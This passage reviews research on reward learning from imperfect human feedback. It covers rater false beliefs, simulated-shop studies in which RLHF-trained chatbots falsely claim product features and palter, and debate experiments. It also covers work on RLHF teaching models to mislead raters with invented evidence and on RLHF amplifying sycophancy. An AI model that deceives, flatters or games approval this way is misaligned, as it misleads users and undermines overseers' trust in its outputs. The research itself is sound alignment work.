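Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security hole, since people don't assign probabilities to every possible run of an agent. The true return is the total value of the features that are present, while the rater's estimate is the total value of the features they think are present. This version of the theory also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads every line of an attempted mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

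In another of their examples, a rater evaluates four pieces of code and fails to notice that one has a security hole. Since the rater never thinks they are looking at a security hole, their feedback contains no information about whether they like or dislike security holes, and is even compatible with a return that rewards them. The ambiguity disappears if the rater also evaluates a fifth piece of code and spots the hole in it. The learner can infer from that rating how much the rater dislikes security holes, then mark down the code in which the rater missed one. A rater can therefore miss some errors as long as they sometimes catch each kind.

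However, the learner needs information about both the hole and the rater's failure to notice it. Lang and Forré suggest getting this information from the internal representations of a capable language model. A modified version of the model would stand in for the rater. This could be, for instance, the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version from the same training run. Developers would fit a simple scoring function that predicts the rater's feedback from the stand-in's representations, then apply that function to the full model's representations.

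They present this as a speculative proposal and did not test it. One weakness they mention is that a prompted model might imitate a naive rater in its output while representing the truth internally. The scoring function would then learn to associate high ratings with security holes the rater had missed, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

### False beliefs in human feedback

The theory assumes that raters' beliefs about the world affect their feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* by having 211 people help a cartoon elf plan routes to a cookie on maps full of holes. They randomly told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped toward the holes. All participants had the same goal, and none saw the elf carry out a plan.

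Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. Those who thought slipping was more likely favored routes farther from the holes. By changing this belief, the instructions shifted feedback by an estimated 0.46 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.28 to 0.65), with no reliable difference among the three kinds of feedback. If the elf's designers assumed that everyone knew the ground conditions, they would wrongly conclude that some people prefer longer routes for their own sake.

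The change in measured belief accounted for only part of the instructions' effect, about 56% on maps that looked dry and 33% on icy ones. Some participants may have simply done what the instructions seemed to call for, although Shaheen and colleagues worded them as descriptions of the ground to avoid this. A single five-point rating is also a rough measure of belief. Because only the instructions were randomly assigned, the estimate of how beliefs affected feedback is partly correlational. Most participants were undergraduates, the false beliefs were unusually stark, and nobody trained a reward model on the results. Still, the experiment supports the assumption that people's feedback combines what they want with what they think is true.

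Raters can also misjudge what the AI can do. In an example from Dandekar, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better only if the car drives well, so a rater who overestimates the car may teach it to take a road it can't handle. In Dandekar's simulations, the trained policies usually performed best when the rater's beliefs about the AI were close to what it could achieve after training, and they often performed worse when the rater assumed it would behave perfectly.

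### From log files to written answers

A rater can usually read all of a written answer, and the reward model receives all of it too. Emmons pointed out to Filan that when someone asks a chatbot who the first US president was, the user can read the whole conversation and nothing happens in the background. But the rater may not know the fact that decides whether the answer is right. Emmons said that differences in knowledge and computing power were part of the motivation for the original paper, but that it contains nothing precise about them. The feature-based version fits this case better because it allows raters to misjudge what they can see.

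For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a rater is 70% sure that the capital of Australia is Sydney and 30% sure it is Canberra. "Sydney" then has an observation return of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3, so the rater picks "Sydney" 60% of the time. The loss on this pair is lowest when the reward model scores "Sydney" 0.4 higher, even if the network encodes that the capital is Canberra.

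The two answers are different texts, however, whereas a success and a concealed failure produced identical logs. A reward model that knows the capital could therefore, in principle, score "Canberra" higher. The prediction that it won't depends on unlimited data, which would determine the score of every possible answer. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible answers, and the reward model has to generalize to the rest.

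The theory leaves out how a reward model generalizes. If raters are mostly right, nearly all of their choices fit both the facts and common belief, and the pretrained network may encode both that Canberra is Australia's capital and that many people think it is Sydney. The reward model could use the fact to score new answers more accurately than its raters would, or use the common misconception to predict their mistakes. Only experiments can show whether pretrained knowledge overrides wrong labels.

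The theory also assumes the policy can see everything. An agent can usually see whether an installation failed, but a language model may not know its answer is wrong. It can still learn to increase the overestimation error if a confident tone makes the rater more certain of that answer.

The original version of the theory fits best when an answer depends on something the rater hasn't looked at, such as the web pages a chatbot read or the code it ran. When a chatbot cites a page, for example, the link is part of the observation, while the page's contents belong to the state. If raters assume that a cited page supports the claim, an irrelevant link raises the observation return as much as a relevant one. This would explain why Search Arena's voters gave irrelevant citations about as much credit as supporting ones. Overjustification would then mean adding sources and explanations to a correct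 answer because raters wouldn't otherwise believe it, even though the reader would have preferred a single sentence.

These explanations are plausible, but the voting data can't confirm them because nobody recorded what the voters believed about the pages. A better test would show some raters the relevant passage and others only the link, so that what the raters see changes while the facts stay the same.

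## What changes when raters see different evidence about the same facts?

If raters reward answers for looking good, showing them more evidence should change their judgments even when the answers and the facts stay the same. Several experiments found such changes. Shoppers lowered their ratings of a misleading chatbot after finding out what they had actually bought, and judges chose correct answers more often when a second model could argue back or when they could run the code in an answer. But most of these experiments measured what a trained chatbot wrote or how often a judge was right, so they provide little direct evidence about reward model scores.

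### Four combinations of facts and evidence

An ideal experiment would vary the facts and the visible evidence separately. Suppose each answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" comes with a quoted passage, either from an encyclopedia that names Canberra or from a careless travel blog that names Sydney. That gives four combinations:

| Answer | Quoted passage | Score that follows the facts | Score that follows the evidence |
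| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | Names Canberra | 1 | 1 |
| Canberra | Names Sydney | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney | Names Sydney | 0 | 1 |
| Sydney | Names Canberra | 0 | 0 |

The two scores differ only in the middle rows, where a true answer has unfavorable evidence or a false answer has favorable evidence.

Ordinary preference data contain few comparisons in which only the false answer has a supportive passage, because true answers usually have better evidence. Suppose a reward model gives a points for being true and b points for having a supportive passage. When only the true answer has a supportive passage, it scores a + b points higher than the false one, so a model with a = 1.5 and b = 0.3 makes the same prediction as one with a = 0.3 and b = 1.5. When only the false answer has one, the gap is a − b. The first model then predicts that the true answer wins 77% of comparisons, and the second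 predicts 23%.

As with hedges, a score that follows the evidence is reasonable when the network encodes nothing about the fact. The middle rows are therefore most informative for questions where the network encodes the answer, because the score could have reflected that answer instead of the passage.

The test above works because the passage is part of the text the reward model scores. But raters often see evidence the reward model never receives, such as a web page they looked up. To find out whether that evidence mattered, researchers would have to train two reward models on the same answers, one with labels from raters who saw it and one with labels from raters who didn't, and compare their scores.

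### A shop where only the chatbot knows the products

In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied how much raters knew when they gave feedback. They built a simulated online shop in which a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. Each product has eight features, such as a television's resolution, and the chatbot receives a table that lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer, played by a larger language model during training, can't see the table and has to ask the chatbot. Each customer needs one particular feature, and some also want to pay as little as possible.

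Because the researchers wrote the table, they could calculate how well each customer really did. This utility is

- 0 if the customer buys nothing,
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature,
- 1 if the product has the feature and the customer has no price preference, and
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the customer wants a low price and the product has the feature.

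For example, if two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, a price-conscious customer who buys the more expensive one gets 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

Customers gave feedback at one of three points. With *immediate feedback*, they judged the chatbot right after the conversation and their decision, before learning anything about the product. With *partial hindsight*, they first found out whether the product they bought had the feature they needed. With *oracle hindsight*, they first received full information about the outcome. Liang and colleagues then trained chatbots on each kind of feedback.

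In one scenario, the customer needed an 8K television, but all three options had only 4K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them were 8K, and the customer bought one for $1,021, resulting in a utility of −1. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight replied that none qualified, and the customer left, resulting in a utility of 0.

The averages for chatbots based on Llama 2 7B follow the same pattern. The table includes results for PPO, which trains the policy against a reward model, and DPO, which trains it directly on the preference data. Satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1.

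| Training method | Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbots trained on immediate feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average utility was −0.71, and buying nothing would have given them 0. Only a purchase without the required feature has negative utility, so at least 71% of customers must have made one. The 0.18 average is harder to judge, because even a completely honest chatbot would average less than 1 when some scenarios have no product with the feature.

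Utility was significantly lower with PPO than with DPO when both used immediate feedback. This could be because optimizing against a reward model exploits uninformed ratings more thoroughly, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that the reward model is the cause.

During training, a language model simulated what happened after the conversation, and this hindsight didn't have to be very good. When Liang and colleagues ran the simulation with the small model they were training instead of the large one, PPO still produced a utility of 0.12.

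### Hiding the price as well

In some scenarios the customer sees the three prices from the start, but in others only the chatbot has them, so there is a second fact it can misstate or leave out. Liang and colleagues present one such conversation as a failure of partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the $950 one, for a utility of 0.81. With partial hindsight, the customer would then learn that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain.

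Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but on average it raised utility under PPO only slightly, from 0.18 with partial hindsight to 0.24. Liang and colleagues infer from this that the underlying problem is mostly people's mistaken predictions of what will happen, and that partial observation, which Lang and colleagues studied, matters less. The two are hard to separate in this shop, because customers mispredict a product only when they can't see its features.

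*RLHS* also contains a proof that later feedback is more accurate. Suppose the benefits of a purchase arrive in steps, each counting only γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit in one step can vary by at most w. Feedback given N steps after the conversation then misjudges the difference between two chatbots by at most

γ^(N+1) × w / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9w for immediate feedback and about 1.1w for feedback after 20 steps. The proof assumes that people can accurately judge the benefits they have received so far. The dishwasher customer could not, because they didn't know about the cheaper model.

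### People who learn the outcome

In the human study, 200 people shopped in ten of these scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were based on Llama 3 8B. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and received answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

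| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first column gives the cleanest comparison, because the same people rated the same conversation twice and only their information changed in between. Their average rating fell by 1.09 points. The drop was probably larger among buyers, since the average includes people who bought nothing and so learned nothing new.

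Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, although one had made false claims in eight of the ten scenarios and the other in none. These first ratings correlated significantly with utility only for the chatbot trained with partial hindsight. How well ratings track the facts can therefore depend on which model people are rating. A developer who checks ratings against outcomes while the chatbot is still honest might find a good match, which could then disappear as training changes the chatbot.

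Liang and colleagues' results come from only ten scenarios with answers written in advance, so their tiny p-values overstate how certain it is that other products and conversations would produce the same effect. They did check whether their simulated customers behaved like people. In another ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same chatbot as the majority of 30 participants every time, and its purchases matched people's in 95% of cases. This makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of the language model that played the customer, at least in this simple shop.

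### Same view for the customer, different facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran the reverse experiment on chatbots from the *RLHS* project, changing the hidden facts while keeping the customer's view the same. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without caring whether it is true.

For each of 1,200 scenarios, the team made three versions that differed only in the chatbot's table. The cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. A language model then classified what the chatbot had claimed about that product. These are the results for Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF on immediate satisfaction:

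| Chatbot's information about the feature | Claimed it was present, before RLHF | Claimed it was present, after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, the chatbot's claims still depended on the facts, but far less than before. Before RLHF, the chatbot was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the feature when it was present than when it was absent. Afterwards, the difference was 30 points. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

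Lang and colleagues' theory predicts some increase in false claims, because customers who give immediate feedback can't tell a false promise from a true one. The experiment shows how large the effect is. When the feature was absent, the chatbot usually contradicted the correct information in its prompt.

Another possible explanation is that training damaged the model's ability to read the table. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether the product had the feature and recorded p, the probability it gave to "yes". They compared this with the claim to the customer, y, which is 1 if the chatbot said the feature was present and 0 if it said it was absent. Their Bullshit Index is

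BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its own probabilities or consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would. An index near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still represented the truth but reported it less reliably.

That conclusion is plausible, but the index alone doesn't establish it. If a chatbot claims the feature in nearly every conversation, y varies little, which can weaken the correlation regardless of why the chatbot makes the claim. The question used to obtain p also allowed only "yes" or "no", although some features were unspecified. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

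### True sentences that mislead

A chatbot can also mislead customers without making a false claim. In one *Machine Bullshit* scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. The table listed two models with this filter and didn't specify the filter type of a third, cheaper one. Before RLHF, the chatbot named the two suitable models and said which was cheaper. Afterwards, it recommended the third as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price and bagless design. It didn't mention that the filter type was unspecified, or that another model certainly had the right filter.

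Liang and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. They estimated how much utility customers lost when a response contained it, holding three other kinds of misleading language constant. The loss was 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, more than for any of the other three. These estimates depend on a language model's judgment of which responses contained paltering. When people judged responses from other scenarios for paltering, they barely agreed with one another, and the model matched the majority 70% of the time.

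Paltering complicates the four-cell design, which treats an answer as either true or false. Each sentence about the vacuum cleaner might be true while the recommendation as a whole misleads the customer. An answer here would count as correct only if it included the relevant facts and made no false claims.

### What the reward model might have learned

Neither shop study reports how a reward model scored particular answers, although PPO requires a reward model. A direct test would be to train one reward model on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback about the same conversations, then compare how they score false promises.

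The result would depend on whether the reward model receives the chatbot's table. If it does, it can learn from hindsight feedback to check promises against the table. If it doesn't, a true promise and a false one may look identical, and hindsight can only teach the reward model how reliable promises are on average. Suppose a share q of promised features turn out to be present, and the customer has no price preference. The average utility of a promise is then

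q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

With q = 0.7, that utility is 0.4, while the utility of "None of our products has this feature" is 0 because the customer buys nothing. Even perfectly informed feedback would then train the reward model to score a false promise above an honest refusal. If the policy responds by promising more often, q falls, but the reward model's scores stay the same until someone trains it on new conversations.

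The shop also lacks one of the two decisive cells, true claims with misleading evidence against them, because hindsight is always accurate. Immediate feedback covers the other cell, false claims with favorable evidence. Researchers could add the missing cell by sometimes giving customers an incorrect product label after the purchase.

### Judges who can't read the story

In an older line of experiments, language models argue about deciding evidence that the judges can't see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The judges, who were people or language models, never saw the story. In one condition, they had no help. In consultancy, a model that had the story argued for one answer, which was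 wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In debate, two models that had the story argued for opposite answers.

| Help for the judge | Language-model judges | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| One model arguing (consultancy) | 54% | 78% |
| Two models arguing (debate) | 76% | 88% |

For comparison, a language-model judge with the full story got 92.5% right. The researchers capped the arguments at 900 words in total in both conditions, so more text doesn't explain debate's advantage.

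The consultancy results indicate how much judges' verdicts depended on the facts. If judges accept the model's answer with probability A when it is right and B when it is wrong, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (A − B)/2

An accuracy of 78% means people accepted correct answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was only 8 points for language-model judges, so they followed the argument they heard almost regardless of whether it was true. If a consultant were so persuasive that judges always agreed, accuracy would fall to 50%.

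Khan and colleagues also made the arguing models more persuasive. Each model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a GPT-4 model that had not read the story picked the most convincing one. This resembles optimizing a policy against a reward model that has no access to the facts. In consultancies, the selection helped models arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones, and the judges' accuracy fell. In debates, it helped models arguing for right answers more, and accuracy rose.

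Debate probably worked this well partly because a tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only those. Invented quotations went unmarked, and if a model quoted selectively, its opponent could quote the passage it had left out. Ordinary RLHF has neither of these safeguards. Raters usually compare two answers, but neither answer is written to expose the other's mistakes.

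*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points to similar risks when people hear only one side. In the study, language models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people. When people were unsure of the answer, false claims were as persuasive as true ones. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to mislead, but only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped language models less than it helped human persuaders, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general.

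The human judges in Khan and colleagues' consultancies did much better than this. They had verified quotations and could question the model, and the researchers had selected 21 of 30 recruits based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Any of these could explain the difference. Raters who produce preference data may be more like one group or the other, depending on how carefully the developer selects them and what they can check.

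### Raters who can search and run code

Raters can check answers themselves instead of relying on a second model to point out errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models as raters. Their system first selects tools that might help. For factual answers, it splits the text into individual claims, searches the web for each one and records whether the results support it. For programming and mathematics, it runs code. A language model then reads these findings along with both answers and chooses the better one.

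The team built three sets of difficult answer pairs. For the first, GPT-4o mini wrote two long factual answers to each question, and the researchers inserted errors into one. The second paired correct solutions to 310 competition programming problems with failed attempts by GPT-4. The third paired GPT-4o's wrong answers to 116 grade-school mathematics problems with the correct answers.

| Pairs | Rater without tools | Picks the correct answer, without tools | With tools |
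| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

Fact-checking seems to have improved accuracy a lot with the simple prompt, but most of that improvement was possible without a web search. Adding detailed instructions to write its own answer first and then compare raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points. The model evidently encoded many of the relevant facts but didn't use them when prompted only to pick the better text. So a rater, and perhaps a reward model, can judge an answer by its surface features even when it has enough information to detect the error.

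The two results with tools for long factual answers are also not independent, because the system has its own instructions and uses the original prompt only when it finds no tool useful. That happened in at most 2.2% of these cases, so the 80% doesn't show what the detailed prompt and the tools could achieve together. Human annotators picked the correct answer 77% of the time, excluding the 18% of judgments that were ties.

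The programming results do more to separate correctness from surface appeal. Without tools, every rater did worse than chance, preferring the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that language models may prefer text that resembles their own, which would put the correct solutions at a surface disadvantage because GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. With evidence from running the code, the raters chose the correct solution over 70% of the time. The solutions didn't change, so the improvement must come from the new evidence or the system's different instructions, and instructions alone are unlikely to explain an increase of 34 to 40 points.

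Tools helped much less in mathematics. Accuracy remained around 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version of the tool-using system. But on a different mathematics benchmark, the system did better than GPT-4o with the detailed prompt. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 of the system's errors on various tasks. In 18 cases, the rater made the same mistake with and without tools. In nine, it used the wrong tool, for example by fact-checking two answers when the better one was a refusal to help with something dangerous.

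The fact-checker also depends on a language model to interpret the search results and doesn't separately verify the pages it finds. If the travel blog comes up first, it may accept "Sydney" as correct. Checking claims one at a time would miss most paltering, since the individual claims are true.

These experiments improved the raters' labels, but Findeis and colleagues did not train a reward model on those labels. A standard reward model would receive only the two programs, without the results of running them. It might learn to recognize some of the bugs that the tests revealed, or it might learn to score solutions in GPT-4's style lower, because they were wrong in every pair in this set. Researchers could instead give the reward model the tools, as Hu and colleagues did with search. Findeis and colleagues tried Themis, an earlier reward model of this kind, on their pairs and had limited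 success.

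## Does training on human approval make models more persuasive but no more accurate?

Training a policy against a reward model can turn a slight preference in the scores into a strong tendency in the policy's answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that such training made wrong answers more convincing to people while accuracy barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found that in one of the tasks, the reward model never received the stories the questions were about. When they supplied the stories and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Training on approval can therefore favor persuasion or accuracy, and which one it favors seems to depend largely on the information the reward model and the policy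 receive.

### Two tasks with answer keys

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards for an answer: its correctness, a human rater's approval, and the reward used in training, which stands in for the rater. If training raises approval but not correctness, the policy has become more persuasive but no more accurate. They call this "unintended sophistry" because nobody instructed the policy to mislead people.

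One task came from QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, built on Llama 2 7B, had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. The other task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it produced the right output on every unit test for its problem. The problems had 34 tests on average.

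For QuALITY, the team trained policies against two reward models. The task-specific model was trained on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about QuALITY stories, collected for Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. The general model was trained on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes.

APPS had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the team wrote a rule instead. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The APPS results therefore come from a hand-written imitation of raters, not a learned reward model. The rule matched raters' verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters. Full correctness was a weaker predictor of the verdicts, with a correlation of 0.49.

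Human raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so the raters could search it but not read all of it. For APPS, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

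### More approval for the same accuracy

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

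Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per comparison, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Nor can less careful rating, because raters used the full three minutes both times on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on APPS programs from the trained policy (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of individual raters made more errors after training, so the result doesn't depend on a few easily misled raters.

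The error rates also show that after training, approval was no longer a useful sign of correctness. The policy's QuALITY answers were right about half the time, so the formula for consultancy in the previous section applies. Before training against the task-specific reward model, raters accepted correct answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Afterwards, they accepted correct answers about 17 points less often. With the general reward model, the difference shrank from 18 points to 4. These are rough estimates from a small sample, and the team counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection. The negative difference may be partly due to chance.

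Before training, many of the policy's arguments for wrong answers were easy to dismiss. One defended the first option and then switched to the second. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence, which was often invented, looked more relevant. In one case, the policy argued that open-access journals would bring publishers more money, and cited billions in yearly benefits to the British and American economies. The rater agreed, pointing to the statistics.

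After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on running them. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on correctness, rewarding only the right option on QuALITY and only programs that passed every test on APPS. Raters judged answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. On QuALITY, raters often chose "I'm not sure", presumably because the policy wasn't rewarded for writing better arguments.

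This comparison shows that the training method could improve accuracy when the reward depended on accuracy. It doesn't show what was wrong with the other rewards, because an answer key differs from a preference-trained reward model in two ways. It contains the correct answers, and scores based on it don't depend on how well a response is argued.

### A reward model without the story

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment's QuALITY task with the general reward model, using the published code. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly, from about 52% to about 50%. But their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. Even the published checkpoint from before RLHF answered B 88.5% of the time.

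The cause was in the code, which gave the policy only the first few hundred tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these excerpts contained enough information to determine the correct answer, and it rated 88.6% of the training excerpts and 86.4% of the validation excerpts insufficient. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's response, with none of the story. A policy that always answers B is right about half the time, and a reward model without the story cannot check its answers, so the most obvious way to raise the reward was to make better arguments.

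Chandna and colleagues made three changes:

- They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can process much longer texts.
- They had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and gave the reward model more detailed instructions, including a warning not to trust quotations that didn't match the story.

Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. Some of that gain may come from learning the required format. The policy sometimes ran out of space before stating its choice, especially early in training, and these unfinished answers probably counted as wrong. That would explain why the published training curve begins at 36%, even though an 8-billion-parameter model with the whole story should do better than guessing from the start. Even so, 72% is far above chance, so the reward must have favored correct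 answers to some extent.

The team also tested the new model and prompts with the original shortened stories and without showing the reward model any story. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell, so the reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, had already disappeared. Missing text therefore can't be the whole cause of the original decline, although the summary of the reanalysis treats it as the only cause. The model or the prompts must also have contributed, and the team didn't test these separately.

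But that definition is narrower than the problem that worried Wen and colleagues. A policy whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays at 50% would still mislead people more often. The reanalysis could not show whether this happened because it had no human raters.

### What was each experiment a test of?

In a reply published with the reanalysis, the original team said they left out the story on purpose. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long text for every answer, and that the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments hadn't seen the stories either. They also said that shortening long texts is common in training software, and that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that Khan and colleagues' judges had help, such as verified quotations and an opposing debater, and that the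 original paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix to the paper does list the reward models' inputs without a story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the list as shorthand.

Whether the team intended this matters less than how closely the setup resembles ordinary RLHF. It didn't even match the conditions of the study's own raters, who had the story on screen and could look things up. That mismatch makes one result more striking, because the policy learned its arguments from a reward model that couldn't see the story, yet those arguments still misled people who could. The reanalysis doesn't dispute the human ratings, so they remain good evidence of what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts.

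Since the reanalysis restored the story for both at once, it leaves two combinations untested:

| | Reward model has the story | Reward model doesn't have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy has the story | Accuracy rose to 72% | Not tested |
| Policy has a short excerpt | Not tested | Accuracy stayed near 50% |

In practice, the policy often has access to evidence that the reward model lacks. A chatbot may read several web pages before it answers, while a standard reward model scores only the prompt and the answer. Access to the facts could still help the policy if true answers are easier to defend, but the reward model couldn't distinguish a real quotation from a convincing fake.

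The closest available evidence comes from the simulated shop in the previous section, where only the chatbot had the product information. Liang and colleagues found that after RLHF, more than 80% of the chatbot's responses received a perfect satisfaction rating, but all four kinds of misleading language they measured became more common.

The reanalysis covers only one of the three training setups. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, which lacked the same information in training and in use, or the programming task. In that task, they found that a 384-token limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the same limit applied to the programs. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be surprised if it explained most of the effect. Regardless of the limit, a reward based on two easy tests would do little to train the policy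 to pass the other 32.

### How optimization enlarges a small preference

Training can cause problems even if the reward model gives some weight to correctness. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculated how a reward model's slight preference for sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, can become a much larger one in the policy.

RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If training finds the best possible solution, the new probability of each answer is

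new probability = original probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original policy, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^(β × score gap).

Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The original policy corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees the other 20%. Raters choose agreement in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2.

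| Strength of optimization (β) | How often the policy agrees with the user |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The reward model in this example predicts the raters' 55–45 split exactly. The policy turns that split into 93–7 because it is trained to produce high-scoring answers, not to match the raters' proportions. The values of β are only illustrative, because the policy's split depends on β times the score gap, and the scale of the scores depends on the reward model.

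Shapira and colleagues prove that, with many possible answers, agreement becomes more common exactly when the original policy's agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than its correcting ones, where r is an answer's reward score and β is the strength of optimization. When optimization is weak, agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average score. When it is strong, a few answers with very high scores can decide the result.

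For example, suppose the original policy agrees with the user half the time and every correction scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score −1 and 1% are charming enough to score 3. The average agreeing answer scores −0.96, so the reward model seems to discourage sycophancy. At β = 1, agreement does fall, from 50% to 36%. But at β = 2 it rises to 81%, because the policy gives the charming answers much more often. Most tests of reward models compare average scores, which would wrongly suggest that agreement falls in this case too.

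The result also depends on the original policy. If its outputs almost never agree with a particular false belief, moderate optimization has very little to amplify. This may be why optimization more easily pushes policies toward persuasive errors on questions where they were already uncertain.

### From raters' choices to a biased reward

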